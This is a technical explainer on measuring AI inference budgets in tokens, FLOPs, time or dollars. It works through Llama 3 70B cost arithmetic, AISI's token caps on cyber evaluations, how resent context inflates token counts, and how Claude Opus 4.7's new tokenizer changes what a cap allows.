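# Choosing the unit of an inference budget: tokens, FLOPs, wall-clock time or dollars

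## What an inference budget is and how its four units convert

An inference budget limits how much computation an AI system may use on one task. Inference means running a trained model. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often shorter than a word, and each additional token requires more arithmetic, time and money. A budget can therefore limit the number of tokens, the number of arithmetic operations, the wall-clock time or the amount of money. Arithmetic is usually counted in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, such as additions and multiplications; "FLOP/s" means FLOPs per second. A hard cap stops the run when the system reaches it, while an advisory cap only tells the model how much it may use.

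The usual reason for a cap is to control spending. An agent, a model that works through many steps with tools such as a command line, can run for hours without making progress. *Setting Limits*, part of the manual for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s testing software, Inspect, recommends limits because agents get stuck on tasks they can't realistically finish, and because a command they start may never return. When a run reaches its cap, Inspect ends it and scores whatever the agent has produced, nearly always as wrong.

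Testers also need caps to compare systems, since otherwise one system may win by using more resources. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) writes an agent's score as a function s(x) of its expenditure x, and notes that evaluators typically fix one x and report every agent's score there. This works well if scores level off early, but if they keep rising, the result depends on where the tester set the cap.

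A cap can also limit what a system can do. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that agents solved more tasks, including hacking exercises, as testers raised the token budget, and that newer models gained more from the increase than older ones. A developer worried about a dangerous ability could in principle limit it with a cap. But testers who set a low cap can miss an ability that a user with more money would find.

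Inspect lets testers cap a task in tokens, clock time, dollars and a few other units, such as the number of times the agent calls the model. The sample settings in its manual allow about 500,000 tokens, 15 minutes or $2.00 for one task. These figures are only illustrations, and there is no fixed rate for converting one into another. To convert them, a tester has to know how the chips run the model.

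### How a language model spends computation

A language model is a large network of numerical weights, or parameters. To produce text, the system runs its input through the network once (a forward pass) and gets a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, points out that a naive program would reprocess the entire text for each new token. Real systems avoid this by storing two kinds of intermediate result, keys and values, for every earlier token in a KV cache. Each step then processes only the newest token.

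Inference has two phases that take very different amounts of time per token. In prefill, the system reads the prompt, and the chips can process many of its tokens at once because they all exist already. In decode, the system writes the answer, normally one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it.

Decode makes poor use of the hardware because it is limited by memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch numbers to do arithmetic on. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025), a paper from Epoch AI, puts the peak arithmetic rate of Nvidia's H100 chip at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and its memory bandwidth at about 3.3 terabytes a second. If each weight takes up two bytes, fetching it takes about 300 times as long as the two operations it contributes to one token, so a chip serving a single user would be idle nearly all the time.

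Operators deal with this by serving many requests together in a batch, so that all of them share each fetch of the weights. Erdil's formula for the batch size at which fetching and arithmetic take equally long is

batch size = bytes per weight × peak FLOP/s ÷ (2 × memory bandwidth),

which comes to about 300 requests on the H100. How To Scale Your Model arrives at 240 for the TPU v5e, a Google chip. Batches that large are hard to reach in practice. Enough users have to want an answer at the same moment, and each of them brings a separate KV cache, which takes up memory and which the chips must fetch at every step without any sharing.

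Utilization is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic rate that does useful work. For a 70-billion-parameter model, Erdil estimates it at about 17% in decode and expects 50% or more in prefill.

### One answer in four units

Erdil imagines a provider that serves Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, on a machine with eight H100s, at 70 tokens a second for each user and 15% utilization. The model is dense, meaning it uses all of its 70 billion parameters to process every token. Suppose it writes a 10,000-token answer to a very short prompt, and an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour (Erdil assumes $2).

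| Quantity | How to get it | In the example | Who or what sets the new factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | count them | 10,000 | the model, and the task |
| FLOPs | 2 × parameters × tokens, plus attention | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | the model |
| Chip-seconds | FLOPs ÷ (peak rate × utilization) | 9.3 | the operator |
| Dollars | chip-seconds × price per chip-second | $0.0065 | the market |
| Elapsed time | serial steps × time per step | 143 seconds | the model (steps); the model and the operator (time per step) |

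The formula for FLOPs includes a factor of 2 because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, which gives 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOPs per token here. The number of parameters and the model dimensions in the attention term are fixed before the model receives a prompt.

Attention is the operation by which a model relates the newest token to the earlier ones, and its cost grows with the length of the text so far, the context. For each token Erdil adds

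4 × layers × attention heads × size of a head × context length.

Llama 3 70B has 80 layers with 64 heads of size 128, so every token of context adds about 2.6 million FLOPs to the computation of the next token. Over an answer that grows from nothing to 10,000 tokens, this adds 1.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs, about 9% of the total in the table, which is small enough to leave out of a rough estimate. But at a context of about 53,000 tokens, attention needs as much arithmetic as the weights do. If an agent writes the same 10,000 tokens at the end of a 100,000-token working record, the writing alone takes about 4.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs, three times the figure in the table.

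The short formula is in practical use. DatologyAI (2026), in *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency*, took 2 × parameters × output tokens as the cost of an answer when it compared small models that answer questions about images. Its own model of 4 billion parameters wrote about 30 tokens per response. Qwen3.5-4B, a model of the same size and nearly the same accuracy (70.4% against 69.1%), wrote 1,284. Per correct answer this came to 0.41 × 10¹² FLOPs against 14.58 × 10¹², a 35-fold gap. DatologyAI concedes that the formula leaves out attention and the limits of memory, and argues that the omission of attention flatters the wordier model, so that the true gap is if anything larger. Because the two models are equally large, a count of tokens would have led to much the same conclusion. Had one of them held 70 billion parameters, each of its tokens would have cost 17.5 times as much, and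 a token count would have missed that entirely. (Sparse models, which use only some of their weights for each token, need a further correction.)

Converting FLOPs to chip-seconds depends on the operator's choice of chips and batch size. At 15% utilization, the eight H100s together do 1.2 × 10¹⁵ useful FLOPs a second, enough for about 122 users at 70 tokens a second each. The figures in Erdil's imagined case are realistic, because his calculation of an efficient setup for this model on eight H100s gives 69 tokens a second and a batch of 127. If the operator reserved the whole machine for one user at the same speed, the answer would still take the same number of tokens and FLOPs. But it would tie up eight chips for 143 seconds, or 1,143 chip-seconds, and cost 79 cents instead of two-thirds of a cent.

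The operator doesn't fully control utilization, though, because it also falls as the context grows. Erdil calculates the effect for Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters. With 100,000 tokens of context, the chips must fetch 36 gigabytes of KV cache for each new token. At $2 per chip-hour, this fetching alone costs $6.06 per million tokens generated, compared with a total of about $0.52 per million tokens in the 70-billion-parameter example at the same rent. Converting FLOPs into dollars at a constant utilization therefore gives badly wrong results for long agent runs, even after adding the attention term.

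The market sets the price per chip-second, which is hard to determine even for a single day. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a mid-October rate of $2.74 an hour in an index of completed rentals and a provisional median of $3.53 for advertised rates. The example's answer costs 0.71 cents at the first rate and 0.92 cents at the second.

These are costs to the operator. A customer normally pays a listed price per token, which includes the provider's margin. To apply a dollar cap, Inspect multiplies the tokens used by such prices, which the tester supplies in a table. In the manual's sample table, a million output tokens cost $0.50 from one model and $10.00 from another. Ignoring the cost of input tokens, a $2.00 cap would pay for 4 million output tokens from the cheaper model and 200,000 from the more expensive one.

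Elapsed time cannot be calculated from the other quantities. Nine chip-seconds of work took 143 seconds because the model generated the 10,000 tokens one at a time, and each step took about 14 milliseconds. In each step, eight H100s need at least 5 milliseconds to fetch the model's 140 gigabytes of weights. The arithmetic for the whole batch would take about 2 milliseconds at the peak rate, and the chips can do it while they fetch the weights. Much of the remaining time goes to reading KV caches and passing results between chips. Erdil considers such communication delays the main obstacle to fast decoding when contexts are short.

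Prefill is much faster than decoding. Reading a 10,000-token prompt would take the same 1.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs, apart from the attention term, but eight chips at 50% utilization would finish in about a third of a second.

Operators can increase a machine's total output by processing more requests together, but each user then waits longer. How To Scale Your Model calculates this tradeoff for an older 13-billion-parameter Llama model on eight TPU v5e chips, with a context of 8,192 tokens for each request. A step would take 5 milliseconds for one request and 20 milliseconds for sixteen together, so each user would wait four times as long while the machine produced about four times as many tokens per second.

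Larger models generate tokens more slowly, but the slowdown is smaller than the increase in FLOPs per token. By Erdil's rule of thumb, a dense model's speed is inversely proportional to the square root of its parameter count. If a model with 8 billion parameters generates 400 tokens a second, the rule predicts 56 for one with 405 billion, which agrees with what the leading providers on Nvidia hardware achieved in 2024. The larger model needs about 50 times the FLOPs for each token but takes only about seven times as long to generate it, so a time cap restricts large models much less than a FLOP cap does.

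### Scores as curves

The choice of unit became more pressing once researchers began asking for published results to include budgets. Noam Brown, a research scientist at OpenAI, made the case in a June 2026 essay, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, and in a talk with the same title at ICML, a machine-learning conference. He argues that as models become more capable, their performance depends more and more on test-time compute, the computation a system uses while it works on a task. Longer chains of reasoning, software that organises a model's work, and teams of agents all raise scores by using more of it. A single benchmark number is then a poor measure of what a model can do, and it can conceal trends that matter for safety. Brown wants evaluators to publish curves of performance against computation, and AI companies to revise their preparedness frameworks, the rules by which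 they judge whether a model is dangerous, to allow for users who spend heavily.

The horizontal axis of such a curve can show tokens, cost or time. According to DatologyAI, Brown objects to tokens because counts from different models are not comparable, since the models split text into tokens differently, run at different speeds and have different prices per token. DatologyAI chose FLOPs for that reason. Cost avoids the problem of unequal tokens, but it varies with how the machine is used and rented. In the 70-billion-parameter example, the same answer cost two-thirds of a cent or 79 cents depending on how many users shared the machine, and the rent can change by the week. Time similarly reflects the operator's choice of hardware and batch size as well as the model's abilities, and an operator can charge more for faster service.

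Plotting score against budget removes the need to choose one cap, but the unit can still affect how models rank. Converting tokens to FLOPs stretches the curve of a 70-billion-parameter model almost nine times as much as that of an 8-billion-parameter model. If the small model needs three times as many tokens to reach some score, it looks worse on a token axis but better on a FLOP axis.

According to METR, when scores hardly change with spending, a single score at a reasonable budget is good enough and measuring a curve adds little. When scores do change, the curve may depend on what the agent knows about its budget, since someone who expects to work for a week plans differently from someone who has a day. Recording the score at several points along one long run may therefore give a different curve from starting a new run for each budget and announcing the limit in advance. METR thinks that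 both agents and people should ideally know their budget, but admits that the size of the effect is unclear.

A human expert's work has no token count, so it can't be compared with a model's in tokens. METR notes that the comparison needs a common unit, such as dollars. Although METR uses the time people need as a measure of a task's difficulty, it finds money more natural than time for putting human and model expenditure on the same axis.

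### Three tests for a unit

No unit in the table is correct for every purpose, so it helps to ask the same questions of each.

The unit should be comparable across systems, so that two systems with the same cap get the same amount of whatever resource the cap is meant to limit. A cap of 10,000 tokens gives a 70-billion-parameter model almost nine times the arithmetic that it gives an 8-billion-parameter one. A token cap is therefore useless for equalising computation, though it may be acceptable to a tester who cares about the length of the reasoning.

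An agent can make progress through activities that a budget's unit doesn't count, even without intending to cheat. If the agent writes a program that runs for an hour, a token cap doesn't count that hour. METR holds that expenditure should ideally include all costs, such as the cost of running an experiment. Inspect's "working time" limit subtracts the time an agent spends waiting, for instance for a busy server or a person's approval, so it doesn't count processes that run in the background during the wait. AISI warns that a task can run much longer than its working limit for this reason, and tells testers always to set a limit on clock time as well.

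The units differ in who can measure them. Anyone with a clock can measure elapsed time. Token counts usually come from the provider, and a customer who pays by the token has to take the count largely on trust. To calculate FLOPs, an outsider needs the number of parameters and the dimensions of the attention layers, which companies rarely publish for their leading models. Calculating chip-seconds also requires the utilization, which only the operator knows. For dollars, the customer can read the price on the bill, but only the operator can see the cost of producing the answer.

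## Token caps in the UK AI Security Institute's agent tests

AISI gives an agent 2.5 million tokens for each task in its main suite of hacking exercises. In each self-contained task, the agent must find and exploit a weakness in a target system, such as by taking apart a program or attacking a website. Each task has an estimate of how long it would take a human expert, and AISI timed people on over a third of them. AISI uses an agent's successes and failures to estimate its time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human time, at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time. The horizon was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025.

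AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that a fixed token cap makes results comparable over time and that a low one keeps the time horizon measurable. Without a low cap, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. Even under the cap, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks, each of eight hours or more, on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth as well once AISI removed the cap. AISI acknowledges that the cap of 2.5 million tokens is low and understates what these models can do.

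### What larger budgets revealed

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes a joint experiment in which AISI raised its cap to 50 million tokens and the security company Irregular let agents run for 1,000 turns (calls to the model). For about 8% of AISI's tasks, agents succeeded only after using more than 10 million tokens. The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. At the 50-million-token limit, a run cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

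AISI later measured how the cap affects time horizons. Raising it from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the estimated horizon at the frontier from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour estimate is uncertain, because the longest task in the suite took 12 hours when AISI described the suite earlier in the year. But the effect also appears in another recent model, whose estimated horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, well within the range of the tasks.

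The cap also changes how fast progress appears to be. For models released over the preceding year, the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. This shortens the doubling time by more than a third, for example from four months to two and a half.

AISI's explanation for this pattern is that longer tasks need more tokens. It found the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve each of 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. That minimum rose almost in proportion to the time a person would need. A fixed cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those tasks determine a strong model's time horizon. The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens on such exercises and expects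 that scores would keep rising with larger budgets.

### How McFadyen and colleagues set and converted their caps

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI extended the method beyond hacking. They tested three successive versions each of Claude Opus (4, 4.5 and 4.6) and GPT (5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks. They also reused AISI's data from the hacking suite (capped at 50 million tokens) and The Last Ones (capped at up to 100 million).

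| Benchmark | Limits in earlier publications | Same limits in total tokens | Cap in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 10 minutes to 3.3 hours | 0.93–7.3 million | 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 50–250 turns | 0.47–16 million | 30 million |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million tokens | 1 million | 10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 16,000–64,000 output tokens | 64,000 | 5 million |
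| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 output tokens | 16,000 | 10 million |

Each model ran every task ten times. In five of the runs, it received feedback after each answer on whether the answer was right (on HealthBench, how many points it had earned), and in the other five it received no feedback. It could submit up to 999 answers per run. When the conversation passed 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the earlier turns with a summary that the model wrote, a step called compaction. The researchers also compared one long run with several short ones that used the same total number of tokens.

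The cap covers the input, output and reasoning tokens of the model under test, but not the tokens of judge models. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, which graded answers on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench and ended a run when three or more answers in a row meant the same thing. In the runs with feedback, the agent benefited from the judge's uncounted work. On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions raised the success rate by 25 percentage points with feedback and by 9 without. But most of the benefit of feedback comes from the answer key. Comparing an answer with the correct one takes little computation, so counting the judge's tokens would hardly have made the two conditions equal.

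At most 8% of runs reached the token cap on four of the five benchmarks. On the fifth, TerminalBench, about a third of the runs without feedback reached it. Most of the unsuccessful runs on the other four benchmarks ended because the agent was repeating itself, so a flat curve on those benchmarks may only mean that the agent had stopped trying anything new.

To show how far their caps exceeded normal practice, McFadyen and colleagues had to compare them with other testers' limits on the same scale. In the 61 publications they surveyed, tokens were the most common unit for a limit on computation, but only 19 publications gave a token limit. Fourteen gave a time limit, four gave a limit on turns, and four gave a limit on cost.

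For TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, the researchers counted how many tokens each of their own runs had used by the point where the published time or turn limit would have stopped it. They averaged these counts for each model and took the median of the six averages. The conversion from minutes depends on how fast the providers served the models during AISI's tests, so a tester with slower service would get fewer tokens for the same 15 minutes.

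For Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, they plotted the published output-token limits unchanged on an axis of total tokens. This introduces little error when a model reads and answers one short question, but it would be badly wrong for an agent with many turns.

How time limits are converted to tokens affects what the results seem to mean. TerminalBench sets a different time limit for each task, with a median of 15 minutes, and these limits correspond to between 0.93 million and 7.3 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that going from 7.3 million tokens, the top of that range, to 10 million added 1.3 percentage points, and they concluded that little headroom remained. In its summary of the same work, AISI says that scores keep improving at ten times the usual budget, which is consistent with that finding only if the usual budget is near the bottom of the range.

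### Counting old text again

An agent's software normally sends the model the whole conversation at every turn. The old text is still part of the input even if the provider has kept the KV cache from the previous turn. The paper calls its budgets "all-inclusive", which doesn't make clear whether a token counts each time the software resends it.

The appendix doesn't explicitly say that its token counts include earlier text processed again on each turn, but its conversions leave little doubt that they do. On SWE-Bench Pro, a limit of 50 turns came to 473,000 tokens and a limit of 250 turns came to 16 million, so five times as many turns used 34 times as many tokens. Beyond the fiftieth turn, each turn added about 78,000 tokens on average. The software compacts the agent's conversation at 130,000 tokens, so the agent can't be taking in that much new text every turn.

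The documentation of Inspect, the software that ran the tests, supports this reading. Inspect's token limits cover all tokens by default. When a tester gives input and output different weights, AISI's function reference, *inspect_ai.util*, defines input as the full prompt, including cached tokens. Inspect added a limit on output alone on 8 July 2026, according to AISI's *Changelog* (2026), and the paper dates from June. The caps in the paper therefore almost certainly count old text again at every turn, whether or not it came from a cache.

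The difference can be very large. Suppose an agent adds 1,000 tokens to the conversation in each of 100 turns, which makes 100,000 new tokens. The first turn handles 1,000 tokens, the second 2,000 and the last 100,000. If the whole history counts at every turn, the total is

1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 1,000 × 5,050 = 5.05 million tokens.

With *n* turns of *a* tokens each, the total is *a* × *n*(*n* + 1) ÷ 2, which grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. A cap of 2.5 million tokens would stop this agent after 70 turns and a cap of 50 million after 315, so a cap twenty times as large allows only four and a half times as many turns.

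Compaction weakens this effect by shortening the history. If the software replaces the conversation with a very short summary every time it reaches 130,000 tokens, 50 million tokens last for about 770 turns. If it summarizes at 65,000 tokens, they last for about 1,530 turns. Two testers can therefore report the same cap but allow very different amounts of work. Inspect also lets a tester leave chosen calls out of the count, such as one that writes a summary, so a published cap is hard to interpret without a list of what it covers.

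Token use also depends on the size of an agent's steps. An agent that writes the same 100,000 tokens in 20 turns of 5,000 uses 1.05 million tokens of its budget, about a fifth as much as the agent that took 100 turns. A total-token cap therefore favours models that generate long reasoning and take few actions over models that take many small steps.

Rereading old text from the cache is also much cheaper than processing new text. In the sample price table in Inspect's manual, Claude Sonnet 5.5 costs $10.00 per million output tokens, $2.50 per million input tokens written to the cache, and $0.10 per million tokens read from it. If the model wrote all the new text in the 100-turn example, the run would cost about $1.73. Cache reads would make up 96% of the tokens but 28% of the cost.

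Testers can now avoid much of this distortion. AISI notes that growth in the conversation's input doesn't affect a limit on output tokens, and Inspect has accepted weighted limits since 10 July. Its manual gives an example that counts a tenth of the input plus all of the output, which would reduce the 5.05 million to 595,000. Anthropic's task budgets for Claude count each piece of content only once. McFadyen and colleagues switched to output tokens when they compared how efficiently models solve tasks, and found that newer models needed fewer on four of the six benchmarks they analysed.

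### What an equal cap makes equal

AISI couldn't set a cap in FLOPs for models whose size is secret, but it does get a token count from the provider for every call. When busy servers slow a provider down, an agent with a time limit also gets fewer turns, while one with a token limit just finishes later. To keep time from affecting their results, McFadyen and colleagues allowed 90 minutes for each call to the model and repeated the whole run if a call ran over.

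For a single model, token counts are consistent enough that one set of runs can show how the average score changes with the token cap. The researchers recorded the token count at which each run first reached its best score, so they could calculate the average score at every smaller cap. METR's warning about agents that know their budget applies here. The computation per token varies, because a cached token takes far less than a new one. But with the same model and compaction settings, a larger token budget always means more computation.

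AISI's strongest findings, the 8% of tasks that agents solved late and the jump in a model's horizon from 40 minutes to 4 hours, come from comparing models with themselves at different token budgets. They would hold even if tokens were not comparable between models.

Doubling times depend on comparisons between models, and tokens are a weaker unit for those comparisons because a larger model does more arithmetic per token. If newer models are larger, some of the progress on AISI's chart comes from extra computation that the token cap doesn't measure, and if they are smaller, the chart understates how much more they achieve with the same computation. Outsiders can't tell whether the newer models are larger or smaller. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations of models "at matched budgets", but their own budgets are matched in tokens and may differ widely in FLOPs or dollars.

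Providers also count tokens differently. According to documentation from Lago, a billing-software company, Anthropic's input figure excludes tokens read from or written to the cache, while OpenAI's and Google's figures include them. For one Claude response, the input figure was 13 tokens, although the prompt was 2,816 tokens long. Testing software has to reconcile these figures before it can apply one cap to all models, and it sometimes makes mistakes. In April 2026 AISI corrected Inspect's count of cached input for Google's models, and in July it began to include their reasoning tokens in the output count. Neither change affects McFadyen and colleagues' results, because they tested no Google models.

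Even with reconciled counts, a token can cover a different amount of text in each model. Claude and GPT split text differently, so the one that uses more tokens for the same file reaches its cap sooner.

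## How a new tokenizer changed what a Claude token cap allows

The same token cap can also allow different amounts of text in two versions of a model. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 with a new tokenizer, the fixed procedure that cuts text into tokens. Anthropic warned in its announcement that the same input could produce 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as before, depending on the content. The price stayed at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. A developer who kept an old cap, in tokens or in dollars, therefore usually allowed the new model less text.

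### How a vocabulary determines the count

A tokenizer can only use the pieces in its vocabulary, a list that the developer fixes before training the model. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) describes the most common way to build this list. An algorithm finds the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in a large sample of text and adds the joined pair to the list as a new piece. It repeats this until the list reaches its planned size. For example, it might join "t" and "h" into "th", then "th" and "e" into "the". The tokenizer mostly applies the same merges to split new text.

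Strings that were common in the sample become single tokens, while rare ones break into several. Because developers use different samples and vocabulary sizes, their tokenizers split the same text differently. "Antidisestablishmentarianism" is four tokens for the Fuyu model and nine for the early Llama models.

### Measurements of the Claude change

Anthropic's counting service reports how many tokens a text takes under any Claude model's tokenizer, so outsiders could check the announced range. In *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, the programmer Willison (2026) submitted Opus 4.7's system prompt, the standing instructions that Anthropic gives the model. It took 5,039 tokens under the old tokenizer and 7,335 under the new one, a ratio of 1.46. Claude Sonnet 5 appeared in June with nearly identical counts, and *What's new in Claude Sonnet 5* (Willison, 2026) reports counts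 for several longer documents. The last column of the table applies those counts to a cap of 64,000 tokens.

| Document | Tokens before | Tokens on Opus 4.7 | Ratio | What 64,000 tokens hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Declaration of Human Rights, English | 2,356 | 3,347 | 1.42 | 19.1 copies, down from 27.2 |
| The same, Spanish | 3,572 | 4,753 | 1.33 | 13.5 copies, down from 17.9 |
| The same, Chinese | 3,334 | 3,366 | 1.01 | 19.0 copies, down from 19.2 |
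| A Python program | 44,014 | 56,118 | 1.28 | 4,880 lines, down from 6,220 |

The declaration used to take 42% more tokens in Chinese than in English. The two counts are now almost equal, but only because the English count rose.

A blog post, *opus 4.7* (2026), shows the same pattern across 53 languages and 12 types of data. Token counts rose by 31% for English prose, 22% for code, and 51% for names that programmers make by joining English words, such as "getUserByEmail". Counts for Russian, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese stayed the same. The blogger infers that Anthropic removed long English pieces from the vocabulary, which would explain why counts didn't change for languages in other scripts.

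According to The Decoder's *First token counts reveal Opus 4.7 costs significantly more than 4.6*, the developer Abhishek Ray found that code grew more than prose, the reverse of the other two results. His average ratio for material from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was 1.325, but technical documentation came to 1.47. Because the ratio varies so much between samples, a tester who needs it for a particular benchmark has to measure it on that benchmark's text.

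Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, an overview of a later model with the same tokenizer, gives a typical conversion of about 555,000 words per million tokens, compared with 750,000 for models before Opus 4.7. At these rates, a 64,000-token cap allows about 35,500 words instead of 48,000, a 26% reduction. Allowing 48,000 words again would take a cap of about 86,500 tokens.

Anthropic's *Migration guide* recommends 64,000 tokens as a starting point for the hard limit on a single response when developers run recent Opus models at their highest settings. The limit includes the model's reasoning, and the model isn't shown the limit, so it can't write more concisely to make up for the tighter cap. The guide advises developers to raise their old limits and the thresholds at which their software summarizes a long conversation.

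A cap that allows less text doesn't necessarily lower a model's score. Anthropic reports that on an internal coding test, Opus 4.7 made better use of its tokens than Opus 4.6 at every setting, even with the new tokenizer. A comparison of the two models at the same token cap therefore reflects both Opus 4.7's greater ability and the smaller amount of text it can fit under the cap.

### The effect on agents and on bills

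For an agent, the loss also depends on how its software handles old text. The agent in the earlier example added 1,000 tokens per turn. If the new tokenizer turns those into 1,300, a cap of 2.5 million tokens allows 61 turns instead of 70. The agent loses only 13% of its turns because the last ones, which include the most old text, use the most tokens.

If the software summarizes the conversation whenever it reaches 130,000 tokens, a cap of 50 million tokens allows almost as many turns as before, because each turn still processes about 65,000 tokens on average. But the software now summarizes every 100 turns instead of every 130, so the agent works from a shorter record of what it has done.

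McFadyen and colleagues' Claude results avoid this problem because all three of their Claude models used the old tokenizer, but a study that added current models to their series would run into it. Anthropic's *Token counting* lists Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 among the models that use the new tokenizer, and puts the increase in token count at roughly 30%.

In *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer*, Summerville analysed real spending data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers' models. The data covered over a million requests from users who had switched from Opus 4.6 to 4.7. Because their requests were not identical before and after the switch, he measured the text with OpenRouter's counter, which treats every four ordinary English characters as one token and each character outside that set as a token of its own. For the same amount of text by this measure, prompts came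 to 32–45% more tokens on Opus 4.7 than on 4.6.

Costs rose less, by 12–27% per unit of text. For prompts under 2,000 tokens, they fell by 1.6% because the typical answer was 62% shorter. Summerville attributes the smaller rise for longer prompts to caching. In prompts over 128,000 tokens, 93% of the additional tokens came from the cache, at a tenth of the normal price.

Caching can't be the whole explanation, however. If every part of a request grows by a third and prices stay the same, the bill also grows by a third, whatever share of the request is cached. The longest prompts cost only 15% more, so after switching, users must have drawn a larger share of their tokens from the cache or changed their requests in some other way. If the text and the cached share stay the same, a dollar cap tightens as much as a token cap. Ray's estimate for one 80-turn coding session, as The Decoder reports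 it, is closer to this, with the cost rising 18–32%, from $6.65 to between $7.86 and $8.76.

### Other models and other languages

The change within Claude was about as large as the usual differences between companies' tokenizers. Roberts and colleagues compared ten tokenizers, including those of GPT, Gemini, Llama and the older Claude models. They measured the average number of characters per token in 50 samples of each of eight kinds of text. The most and least efficient tokenizers differed by 20–50% for most kinds of text, and by 100% for emojis and the digits of pi.

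Even with a single tokenizer, how much text a token cap allows depends on the subject. Essays averaged about 25% more characters per token than technical papers, so a cap that leaves room for a long essay may cut off a mathematical argument with the same number of characters.

Some evaluators have responded by comparing dollars instead. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) reports that GPT-4o used about five times as many tokens per run as Claude, but treats the charges as a cleaner comparison. Eighteen runs cost $27 with GPT-4o and $12 with Claude. The gap is smaller in dollars because Claude cost more per token, which has nothing to do with how the models split text. Tokenizer differences as large as those Roberts and colleagues found could explain only a small part of the fivefold gap. Most of it must come from what the two models did, and the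 paper points to GPT-4o repeating computations and carrying long error messages forward.

The differences can be much larger across languages. In *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026) counted the tokens in 2,009 English sentences and their professional translations into Indian languages, using nine public tokenizers. The Marathi translations needed 1.82 times as many tokens as the English on GPT-4o's tokenizer, which GPT-5 also uses, and 5.04 times as many on GPT-4's older tokenizer. A 64,000-token cap therefore allows as much text in Marathi as about 35,000 tokens allow in English on the newer tokenizer, and about 12,700 on the older one. Even on the newer tokenizer, Odia needed 5.01 times as many tokens as English, and Santali needed 13.7 times as many.

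Developers can remove most of this penalty by building a tokenizer for the languages concerned. With the tokenizer for Sarvam-1, an Indian model, Marathi needed only 1.07 times as many tokens as English. That ratio is low partly because Sarvam-1 uses 17% more tokens than GPT-4o for the English sentences. Sarvam-1 needs 1.25 times as many tokens for Marathi as GPT-4o needs for English. Arimbur and colleagues left out Claude because its tokenizer isn't public.

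A single model can also write the same text with different numbers of tokens. A tokenizer always splits a given string the same way, but a model generates its answer one token at a time and may build a word from different tokens than the tokenizer would use. In *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to translate a sentence into German. Two of its answers were identical, but one took 26 tokens and the other 28 because the model had split "südöstlichen" and "Brasilien" differently.

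To see how common this is, they sent 100 prompts to each of several models 100 times and compared the token counts of answers with identical text. When the counts for a German answer differed, the longest version had up to 15% more tokens than the shortest. Differences were more frequent in less widely used languages. They don't necessarily average out in longer answers, because a model that has split a word unusually once tends to do so again. The effect on a cap is small compared with the differences between languages, but it prevents an outsider from recovering the exact count from the finished text, which makes an overstated bill harder to detect.

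### Less text or more computation

When a tokenizer splits text into more tokens, less text fits under a token cap and the model does more computation per word. Each generated token takes its own forward pass, so by Anthropic's conversion, writing 48,000 words took 64,000 passes before the change and takes about 86,500 now. If the model's size stayed the same, the arithmetic that uses its weights grew by 35% per word. With standard attention, the arithmetic for attention grew more, by a factor of 1.82 for the same text, because 1.35 times as many tokens each attend to 1.35 times as many earlier ones.

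If a tester sets a cap to limit computation, the new tokenizer hardly changes that limit. The cap still allows 64,000 forward passes, and each takes about as much computation as before unless the model itself has grown. If the tester instead wants to give two models equal room to read and reason, the cap has become about a quarter tighter in English and has barely changed in Chinese.

The extra passes give the model more computation for each word it writes, but this probably makes up for only part of the loss in words. Once a model has written the first half of a long word, the second half is often obvious, so a pass that produces it is unlikely to help as much as another step of reasoning would. Anthropic does attribute some of the improvement in its models' performance to the new tokenizer.

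A tester who wants to keep the amount of text constant can run old transcripts through Anthropic's counting service under both tokenizers and multiply the cap by the ratio of new to old token counts. If the new count is 30% higher, AISI's cap of 2.5 million tokens would become 3.25 million. The new model could then read and write as much text as the old one, but it would do at least 30% more computation if the two were the same size.

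### Counting characters or bytes

A cap in characters avoids the conversion, because the number of characters in a text doesn't depend on the tokenizer or on how a model split the words into tokens. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) proposes charging customers by the character so that a provider would no longer gain by overstating the number of tokens. At Anthropic's current rate of about 2.5 characters per token, a cap of 64,000 tokens corresponds to about 160,000 characters.

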